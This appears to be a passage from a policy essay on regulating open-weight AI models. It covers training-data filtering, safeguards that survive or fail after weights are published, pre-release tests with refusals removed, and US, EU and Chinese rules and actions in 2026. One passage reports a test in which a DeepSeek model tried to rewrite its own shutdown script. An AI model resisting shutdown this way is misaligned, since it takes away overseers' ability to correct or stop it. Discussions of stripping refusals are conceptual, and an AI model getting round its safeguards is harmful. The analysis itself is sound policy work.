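Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training for tamper resistance. They counted any kind of safety selection, including removing sexual or abusive material and selecting data after pretraining, so a mention does not mean the developer filtered out anything about weapons.

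| Model | Developer and country | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, US | Filtered hazardous biology out of pretraining |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM, US | A full section on safety selection |
| Phi-4, Nemotron Nano | Microsoft and NVIDIA, US | A paragraph each |
| Gemma 3 | Google, US | One to three sentences |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba, China | One to three sentences |
| DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek and Z.ai, China | No mention |
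| Beam | Reflection, US | Filtered out personal data and sexual or similar content |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Removed cyber-related material |

At least one Chinese developer says it has filtered training data to limit a weapons-related skill, though it did so for cyber, where filtering is least likely to work. Alibaba's brief mention of filtering is too general to count as a second case. A developer that reports no filtering may still do it, and may have reasons not to say what it removed.

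Z.ai has at least endorsed filtering. In their joint framework for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences available. They recommend it to developers, but this does not show that Z.ai uses it for its own GLM models.

Western developers are not uniformly ahead on these safeguards. Reflection released Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, in November 2026 and says that filters aimed at individual harms will come in future training. Beam scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test on which the typical expert scores about 33%. The test covers routine laboratory knowledge, not weapons, but the score shows how much biology a current open-weight model contains.

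Some developers may avoid filtering training data because it also denies knowledge to vaccine researchers and other legitimate users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that may avoid this problem by steering the unwanted knowledge into one part of the model, which the developer can later delete. A company could then publish the reduced version and keep the full one for users it trusts. The evidence so far comes from simple stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as removing a model's Spanish. According to the paper, the reduced version would probably still be able to use the deleted information if someone supplied it.

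An attacker also has no reason to spend even $50 on restoring a filtered model if an equally capable download already has the knowledge.

### For which weapons and which attackers step 4 holds

For cyber attacks, step 4 looks true. Nobody has shown that a developer can remove a model's ability to attack software while keeping its ability to write software, which is the main thing customers want from these models.

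For biology, step 4 is too strong as a claim about what is possible. A well-filtered model should be much less useful to a novice who can remove refusals, or download a copy without them, but can't assemble good text to retrain it. Novices are the people developers worry about most. Filtering would do far less against a funded group with a biologist and someone who can train models, because that group could restore what was missing or supply the documents directly, although it would also need the model less.

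Step 4 is mostly true of the models people can download today, even in biology. The strongest result for filtering comes from a model far smaller than current ones, the one major release known to have filtered out hazardous biology showed no visible effect, and most developers do not report trying it. Better filters and wider use could change that, but only for future models.

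## What rules on developers can still do

People use "safeguards" for at least four different things, and publishing a model's weights does not affect them all in the same way. This complicates step 5 of the argument, which is that rules based on developer safeguards fail once a company has published the weights.

### Four kinds of developer safeguard

Refusals fare worst. Anyone with the weights can remove them, or download a copy from someone who already has.

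People who download a model's weights do not get the system-level safeguards that run on the developer's servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports on a November 2026 test by Concordia AI, which concerned loss of control rather than weapons. The DeepSeek model tested tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

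Filtering a model's training data leaves gaps in its knowledge that partly remain after the model is published. The filtering experiments showed that an attacker can train the missing material back in, but only with suitable text. Filtering suits biology better than hacking.

A company decides whether to publish a model's weights before any attacker has them. If it keeps the weights private and nobody steals them, it can keep its filters in place and repair the model's refusals. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses both abilities.

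| Safeguard | After publication | What a rule can still require |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Anyone can remove them | Sensible behaviour for ordinary users |
| System-level safeguards | Exist only where a host runs them | Filters and customer checks at commercial hosts |
| Knowledge kept out of the weights | Lasts until someone trains it back in | Filtering before training |
| Decision whether to publish | Nobody can reverse it | Tests and approval before release |

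Step 5 is therefore true of a rule that lets a company publish a dangerous model because the model refuses dangerous requests, but not of a rule that forbids publishing models with certain abilities, since that rule does not depend on refusals.

A rule about publication can only work before a model is published, though. If a company publishes ten models, and each has a 5% chance of having a dangerous ability that the company's tests missed, the chance that at least one of them has such an ability is about 40%. Once the company noticed, it could do little more than warn people.

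Regulators could respond by demanding better tests or by setting a lower cap on the capabilities of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues favour a lower cap. They reason that a release reaches everyone at once, from casual users to teams with as much skill and computing power as the developer, and that the skilled teams can prepare unsafe versions for the casual users.

### How existing rules treat open weights

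At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government listed Zhipu.ai, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, as a signatory. Other signatories that publish weights included Meta, France's Mistral and the Abu Dhabi institute behind Falcon. MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies, including MiniMax, joined in February 2025.

Each company that signed the AI Seoul Summit commitments promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below them. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* reproduces the text, which has no clause on open releases and mentions weights only to say that companies should protect unreleased ones. Companies also agreed to consider how well their mitigations work against foreseeable misuse. To do this properly,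 a company would have to assume that somebody will remove the refusals, but the text does not require it to test what happens then.

The commitments are voluntary, and companies have not always followed through. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta published its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made separate voluntary promises through an industry alliance. The promises included adversarial testing, data security and transparency, but did not set a capability level above which a company must withhold a model's weights.

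European law goes further. The EU AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It exempts freely licensed open models from some paperwork, but not if they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly four times that many. Developers of such models must evaluate and adversarially test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyber attack, although protecting an open-weight model from theft matters only until its release.

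The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Signatories agree to use safeguards that can withstand attacks, including further training, and to consider how they will distribute the model. This commitment comes closer to a removal test than anything in the other instruments. A company that read it strictly could hardly count refusals as protection for an open-weight model, but the Code does not require a separate test of the model with its refusals removed before publication.

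Tse and colleagues note that under the EU's rules, someone who modifies a model can become its legal "provider" if the changes significantly alter its capabilities or risk. In principle, that could make a person who removes a model's refusals responsible for it. But the European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing power used in the original training, and removing refusals takes far less.

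California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is also binding. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The law does not exempt open-weight models, and its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model. But each company designs its own tests, and the law does not require it to test the model without refusals. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

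President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is voluntary for companies. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency must use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

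The resulting programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, which MacCarthy (2026) criticises in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chip-maker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. One defence of the exclusion is that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. But a review can measure what the model does without its refusals, and that result will also hold for the attacker's copy. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that people can remove the safeguards from closed models too, for example through services that let customers train them further. This understates the difference between open and closed models, since a company can shut such a service down.

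The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). This provision applies to the attacker rather than the developer, so it works the same way whether or not the attacker's model is open.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, pays more attention to open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read this as evidence of growing official concern about the models' abuse. The framework calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users what risks they take on by downloading a model. A year later, the same standards committee, TC260, replaced it with *AI Safety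 Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which acknowledges that people can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers cannot repair every copy. The new version also lists faults of closed models, such as opaque rules that outsiders find hard to audit.

Neither version is law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says version 3.0 is guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick. China has binding rules on generative AI services, but *Beyond the Binary* describes them as mainly about content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

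| Instrument | Binding on companies? | Open-weight models | Test with refusals removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | Covered, with no special clause | Not required |
| Chinese company commitments, 2024 | No | Covered, with no release threshold | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly exempt, unless they pose systemic risk | Adversarial testing, but no explicit removal test |
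| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | No, but helps show compliance with the Act | Covered if they pose systemic risk | Implied, not spelled out |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Covered | Not required |
| US executive order, 2026 | No | Apparently excluded | Unknown, as the tests are classified |
| China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | No | Named as a particular concern | No duty |

The two binding laws both cover large open-weight models, but neither expressly requires a removal test before one is published. Such a test is technically possible, since OpenAI ran one on gpt-oss in 2025 without any law requiring it.

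### The weakest link

Even a good rule may achieve little if it binds only some developers. An attacker does not need every company to be careless, because one capable model is enough:

attacker's best model = the most capable one available without working safeguards

Suppose five developers have models that score 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70 on a test of dangerous ability. If all five publish their models, an attacker can use the one that scores 90. If the four with the best models withhold them and the fifth publishes, the attacker can still use the model that scores 70, just as if the other four developers did not exist.

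How much the four careful developers achieve depends on which developer is careless. If it is the one with the second-best model, the attacker gets 85, only five points lower than if all five had been careless.

The chance that every developer makes a sound decision also falls quickly as the number of developers grows. If each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is 59% with five developers and 35% with ten.

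*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have run unpublished tests, but outsiders could not tell. If OpenAI's test had gone badly and the company had withheld gpt-oss, attackers could have used those models instead.

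Only some of the developers who publish weights matter, though, because a careless company with a weak model adds nothing to an attacker's options. The eleven main releases since 2024 listed earlier came from five companies, two American and three Chinese. A rule that applied to a dozen or so leading developers might cover nearly every model an ambitious attacker would want, at least until training such models became much cheaper.

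### What a delay is worth

The usual reply to the weakest-link problem is that careful developers still delay attackers. In the example, the fifth developer will presumably reach a score of 90 eventually. If that takes six months, the others' restraint has kept the ability from attackers for six months. The same delay occurs at each new level of ability for as long as the fifth developer remains behind.

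The value of those months depends on how fast defenders can use them. Suppose defenders learn of a dangerous ability when the first company reaches it, and need a year to prepare. If that company publishes its model at once, attackers have the ability for 12 months before the defences are ready. If attackers have to wait six months for the careless company's model, that period is halved to six months.

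If the defences take five years, the same delay shortens the danger by only 10%, from 60 months to 54. Cyber defences take closer to one year, and biological defences closer to five. Restraint by some developers therefore helps considerably against cyber attacks, even though refusals and filtering are least effective there. It helps less against biological attacks, unless governments begin to prepare well before anyone publishes the weights.

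Careful developers may also slow a careless one, which cannot build on weights it does not have. But a careless company could train its model on a closed model's outputs and catch up sooner. The reply is strongest while the gap is long and the frontier companies stay careful, and a single careless frontier company would end the delay for everyone.

### Tests before release

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, is the most detailed proposal for repairing governance that relies on developers. Tse and colleagues go through the stages of an ordinary safety policy and ask which parts depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Checking customers' identities and filtering their requests both depend on it, so the framework moves most of the work to the period before release.

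The developer would first test what a skilled attacker could make the model do by modifying its weights. Tse and colleagues call this a necessary step for any open release and want auditors to have full access to the model. They also recommend new tests whenever the training data, the model's tools or the planned form of release changes. A model more capable than the best closed models would also need an outside audit, while one well below the frontier would need only a simplified evaluation.

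The results would place the model in one of three zones:

- Green: the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if someone strips the model.
- Yellow: the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

Green is the demanding part of this scheme, because a model qualifies only if it would still be tolerable without any refusals.

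Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tried the model first, other users then got access through a service, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its evaluations. This gave the partners a head start, but Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from published Firefox fixes, so staging did not keep that ability from the public.

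Under the framework, developers make an overall judgement about the model's abilities, who might use it, where, and how well society could cope. It sets no numerical limits, so two companies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Tse and colleagues accept that developers will weigh the risks differently, which leaves the weakest-link problem largely unsolved.

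DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026. It now approves weights separately from its online service, so a model that is cleared for the service may still stay unpublished. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones, separately for cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews describes three tiers:

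| Tier | Ability in a given area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed ones | Extra safeguards, further analysis and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented margin below the danger line |

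This is a real change for a company that has published most of its leading models, and it addresses some of the weaknesses described earlier. For example, its assessors must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which should make it easier to notice risk building up slowly over many releases.

But the L1 tier depends on what other companies have released. If a careless competitor publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek can publish anything weaker under standard procedures. In the invented example, a competitor's model that scored 85 would move every DeepSeek model below 85 into L1, the easiest tier. One company's mistake would then loosen the rules at another. A fixed limit on ability would avoid this problem.

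DeepSeek's "guardrail-free" test also seems to fall short of a worst-case test. ChinaTechNews reports that the company switches off its service's external filters and tests the model again. This measures how the model behaves as downloaded, but not how it behaves after someone removes its refusals, which OpenAI tested with gpt-oss. A law that only required tests "without safeguards" could let companies choose the easier version, so it would need to specify which safeguards must be removed.

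Published results would help outsiders judge such decisions. DeepSeek says its model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish, but does not promise to release the full analysis of its safety margins. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's most dangerous skills could guide an attacker. A company could still publish the scores before and after removal, the models it used for comparison, and how much effort its testers put in.

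One advantage of open weights is that any competent laboratory can repeat the removal test after release and check the company's figures, which it can do with a closed model only if the developer agrees. The check comes too late to stop that release, but a company that expects it has more reason to report accurately, particularly if the law punishes false reports.

### Duties on hosts

Once weights are public, some control passes to the companies that distribute or run them. Tse and colleagues see platforms such as Hugging Face as the natural place for access controls, and suggest that platforms and other hosts could check customers' identities and monitor use. A distribution platform lets people download the weights, while an inference provider runs the model on its own computers and sends back the answers.

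An inference provider can filter requests and close accounts, much as the original developer could have. Requiring providers to do this would matter mainly for models like Kimi K3 that are too large for most people to run themselves.

A distribution platform sees less, but it can remove stripped models that their makers advertise openly. This would put off casual users, but the makers would also learn to stop labelling the models, and the platform would then have to test uploads. *Beyond the Binary* counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, so the tests would need to be automatic and cheap. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions on a model's use also tend to get lost when someone modifies the model and uploads the result.

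MacCarthy would go further and ban models that fail a safety review. He argues that a US ban could reach the companies that people depend on for access to models, including Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and would push dangerous ones into less convenient parts of the internet. He compares this with bans on guns and copyright infringement, which governments enforce even though some people ignore them.

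The comparison with guns works for casual users and for businesses, which would not risk breaking the law for a slightly better model. It works less well for the attackers in this argument. A gun ban can succeed by making guns scarce, but a single surviving copy of a model can be copied any number of times. A ban on dangerous models would probably reduce the number of people who have one by a large factor, but it would have the least effect on the few people most determined to get one.

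### Who would enforce the rules

A duty to test before release requires someone who can block a release based on the results. At present, that person usually works for the developer. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from its management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek has separated the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, which should help. But the committee still answers to a company that gains users by publishing its models, and 程 asks how anyone will measure the safety margin that an L3 release depends on.

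Outside testers can be more independent without having more power to block a release. DeepSeek commissioned the Concordia evaluation that found the shutdown problem, and the findings came out within days of the new policy, but Concordia could not have blocked a release. CAISI and UK AISI cannot block one either. Their joint tests of Kimi K3 found that it could attack small company networks, and Moonshot published the weights anyway.

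The European Commission has the strongest legal position. It can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but for an open-weight model that would affect only future downloads from lawful sources. The Commission would have to act before a release to prevent it, and although the EU AI Act requires companies to notify the Commission of the largest models, they don't have to wait for its permission. California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, which is far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

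Fines and market access give these authorities some leverage over foreign companies. Chinese developers sell access to their models abroad as well as giving the weights away, and MacCarthy suggests making compliance with American safety rules a condition of entering the US market. A company with many American customers would have to take that condition seriously. But a company that earned its money at home could accept losing the US market and publish the weights from its own country, and people in America could still get a copy. MacCarthy sees companies, customers and computers outside US jurisdiction as the main enforcement problem, and thinks that solving it would require cooperation with China.

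## What one government can do about a release

Step 6 of the argument is that no government can close the gap alone. The United States and China are the natural test of this, because their companies have made all of the main open-weight releases since 2024 and American firms host many of the copies. Both governments considered restricting open weights during 2026, but neither is known to have stopped a major release.

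### American export controls and published weights

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting powerful models with widely available weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Meta had just released Llama 3.1, so any restriction would have fallen mainly on an American company.

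The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world but did not restrict published weights (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it.

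The exemption fits the way export controls work. A licence requirement lets officials stop a transfer before it happens, but once a file is on a public website, there is no particular transfer to stop. The exemption also created an odd incentive, because a company would have needed permission to send a powerful private model's weights to a data centre abroad, but not to release the same weights to the whole world.

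Cheung and Wang quote the Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who argue that uploading weights to a site such as Hugging Face counts as publication under American law, and that this makes it hard for American regulators to stop Chinese models from spreading worldwide.

### The order that switched off two closed models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two closed models, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for cybersecurity professionals. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Khawam writes that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

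According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company announced the shutdown the same day. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that this method had turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It complied but objected that the same standard would halt almost every new model, because no company can yet make its safeguards perfect. It added that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

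Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and its account of the government's reasons is partly guesswork. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that the halt ordered by the government lasted two weeks before Anthropic received limited permission to release Mythos 5. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that by early July the government had also lifted the controls on Fable, after Anthropic added safeguards, while Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations.

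Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the following month, on 16 July, and uploaded the weights on 27 July. For those 11 days, the model existed only on servers that Moonshot controlled. American officials tested it but could not give orders to a company in Beijing. After the upload, not even Moonshot or the Chinese government could have withdrawn it. Kimi K3 stayed available even though its safeguards had not stopped it from attacking simulated networks, while Fable went offline over a narrow flaw in its safeguards. Fable was treated more strictly, despite being better guarded, because it was the model the American government had power over.

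The episode also shows that mistakes about closed models are easier to correct. If the government was wrong to shut Fable down, Fable's users lost a few weeks of access, whereas a government that wrongly allows an open release cannot undo it. Foreign customers, however, could conclude that Washington can cut them off in an evening.

### Sanctions and purchasing bans

In July 2026, officials in Washington turned their attention to Chinese developers. After Kratsios accused Moonshot of training on American models' outputs, known as distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible, as was a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) interpreted these statements as a coordinated signal that the administration would act. Another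 idea in the debate, mentioned in a Lawfare article, was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

These threats were about copying, not weapons, so sanctions for distillation would not apply to a company that trained a dangerous model without copying anyone.

Putting a company on the Entity List also seems unlikely to keep its models out of American hands, because the list mainly restricts what Americans send to the company, not what they download from it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says that a listing would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology without a licence. But Z.ai is already listed under its other name, Zhipu, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes, and Hugging Face, an American company, openly ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. A listing can still make it harder for the company to buy chips, which might slow its next model.

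According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the list for distillation by mid-October. It sanctioned five Chinese entities that month, but these were connected to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

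The government has gone furthest in federal purchasing. In late July the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, though the order became public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that private computers are unaffected and that products other companies have built on DeepSeek are hard to trace. China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and an abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order may help protect government computers, but it does not stop an attacker from getting the model.

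In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. Its recommendations fall under five headings, none of which is a ban on open weights: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information, penalising illicit copying, and setting durable rules with allies.

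The committees are nonetheless alarmed. They cite an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. They conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cyber. AISI had already estimated a gap of four to seven months, so a five-month gap is not new. But AISI had been unsure whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump of April 2026 after the usual lag, and the finding suggests that one of them did.

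The report also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public accounts, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker may have used DeepSeek's own service or run the weights privately. Restrictions on what Americans may buy or download would not have protected the banks in either case.

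As of early December 2026, no federal rule appears to prevent an American company from publishing model weights or a private American from downloading Chinese ones. The voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June apparently does not cover open-weight models.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

A law against publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody writes them line by line or can read them as a programmer reads code, though researchers do learn from studying them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment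 protections regardless.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court if they wanted to suppress a film. A similar rule for model weights seems workable if the government bases its decision on a test of the model with its refusals removed, because it could show the judge the result. A court would probably reject a letter that gave no specific reasons, like the one Anthropic received.

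A Chinese company publishing from China has much less need for the US Constitution's free-speech protections. But an American site that hosts its models could raise the same free-speech objection, which may affect the hosting rules described earlier as well as rules on developers.

### What Beijing has said and proposed

Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Some observers took this as a decision to keep publishing open models whatever the risks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes instead that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Openness was the first of four views that Xi set out. The second was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI secure and controllable,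 and he also urged better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 national AI plan, written before anyone was publishing large language models.

Unnamed people told Reuters that in the weeks before the speech, China's Ministry of Commerce met companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. They said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether the limits would take effect.

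Chinese legal scholars have been more specific. In May, China's top court held a discussion of open-source AI with legal experts, at which Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would file a notice with regulators.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay unpublished, or come out only in a limited and tightly controlled way.

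Huang Li, another scholar, goes further and proposes a negative list that would bar the publication of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Of the Chinese proposals, this comes closest to a fixed limit on a released model's capabilities, and it does not depend on refusals. The weapons part could work if officials tested models with their refusals removed. The cyber part is too broad as it stands, since any model that is good at programming can find some vulnerabilities. Read literally, it would have blocked the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, along with most other models that programmers want.

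Neither proposal is law or government policy, though a major state research fund supports Huang's work. Cheung and Wang note that by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience, which suggests some official sympathy. In August they still described the system as a subject of discussion among scholars and in party media.

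On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft revision of its export catalogue that would add 23 AI technologies to the lists of prohibited and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one stated purpose is to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The outright prohibitions are narrower. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they cover core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and central government work.

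The draft would do little to hold back an ordinary open release. It does not cover technology that is already public, and it would simplify licences for open-source exports. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes these licences as automatic. Companies had to start registering some overseas transfers immediately, and by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final version appears to have been published by early December.

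China's draft covers the transfer of a model itself but exempts its use through websites, apps and other online services. America's June directive did the opposite, treating a foreigner's use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export while leaving published weights unrestricted. The Chinese approach is better for preventing misuse, because a developer can monitor and stop a service but not a downloaded copy. Automatic licences would remove most of that advantage, but registration would at least require a company to tell officials before it publishes a model, giving them a chance to refuse.

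| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule | Rescinded in May 2025 | None, because it exempted them |
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted for Fable, partly relaxed for Mythos by July | None, because both models were closed |
| US sanctions for distillation | Threatened in July, not imposed by mid-October | None on existing copies |
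| US order on DeepSeek | In force | Removes them from federal civilian agencies |
| China's export catalogue | Draft | None, because public technology is exempt |
| Chen's tiers and Huang's negative list | Scholars' proposals | None, because they concern future releases |

### Why Beijing has allowed releases so far

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster therefore infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

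One reason to allow the releases is that China is short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the country had only 5% as much as the United States and was two years behind. That figure may be too low. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that put the United States at about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China at about 15%, or roughly a fifth of the American level. On either figure, China benefits when outside developers improve its models at their own expense. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their products to a model once its weights are public, which makes Nvidia's software less of an advantage.

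Companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. Li Zixuan of Z.ai told an interviewer that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because customers there will not trust its online service. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back one of its most capable Qwen models.

Another consideration is influence abroad. At the July conference, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries access to AI. Zhang Huibin writes approvingly that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them. The House committees see much the same strategy, but describe it as a plan to create dependence.

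Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to see open models as a political threat, though outsiders often assume it eventually will. Webster's reason is that anyone who used a model to organise dissent would still have to reach people through platforms that verify identities and monitor what users write.

Cyber attacks are a more plausible reason for Beijing to change course. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing today's largest models changes little, since few people have the computing power to threaten China with them, and the United States, which has that power, already has better models. This seems too relaxed, because a criminal can rent the hardware, and the Korean break-ins suggest that someone using a Chinese model can already get into large banks. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy quoted by Shen (2026) in the South China Morning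 Post, expects that China may decide such models are too dangerous to release as they approach the abilities of Mythos. In July, Uren also suspected that the flow of highly capable open models was nearing its end, but it had not stopped by November.

### How much each government could achieve alone

Step 6 holds more for the United States than for China. Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model scores 90 on a test of dangerous ability and the best from anywhere else scores 75. If China had always barred its companies from publishing anything above 75, the best model available to attackers would have scored 75, whether or not the United States had done the same. If only the United States had imposed this limit, attackers would still have had the model that scores 90. In mid-2024, when Llama 3.1 led, the two countries' positions were reversed.

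A Chinese restriction would therefore cause a real delay at present, but not a long one. Models already released would remain available, and companies elsewhere would have more reason to publish theirs, because they could win customers who had lost their supply of new Chinese models. American policy could shorten the delay further. The House committees want the United States to build competitive open-weight models, which makes sense as industrial policy, but every improvement in the best American open model reduces what a Chinese restriction could achieve.

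The United States still has some influence over Chinese releases through its controls on advanced chips. AsiaOne reports that these controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls. They affect how soon a Chinese company can train a given model, but not whether it publishes the weights. An article in Just Security points out that export controls on open models would do little about misuse inside the United States, and would require checks on who is downloading the models, which would end open access in any normal sense.

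### The Hugging Face investigation

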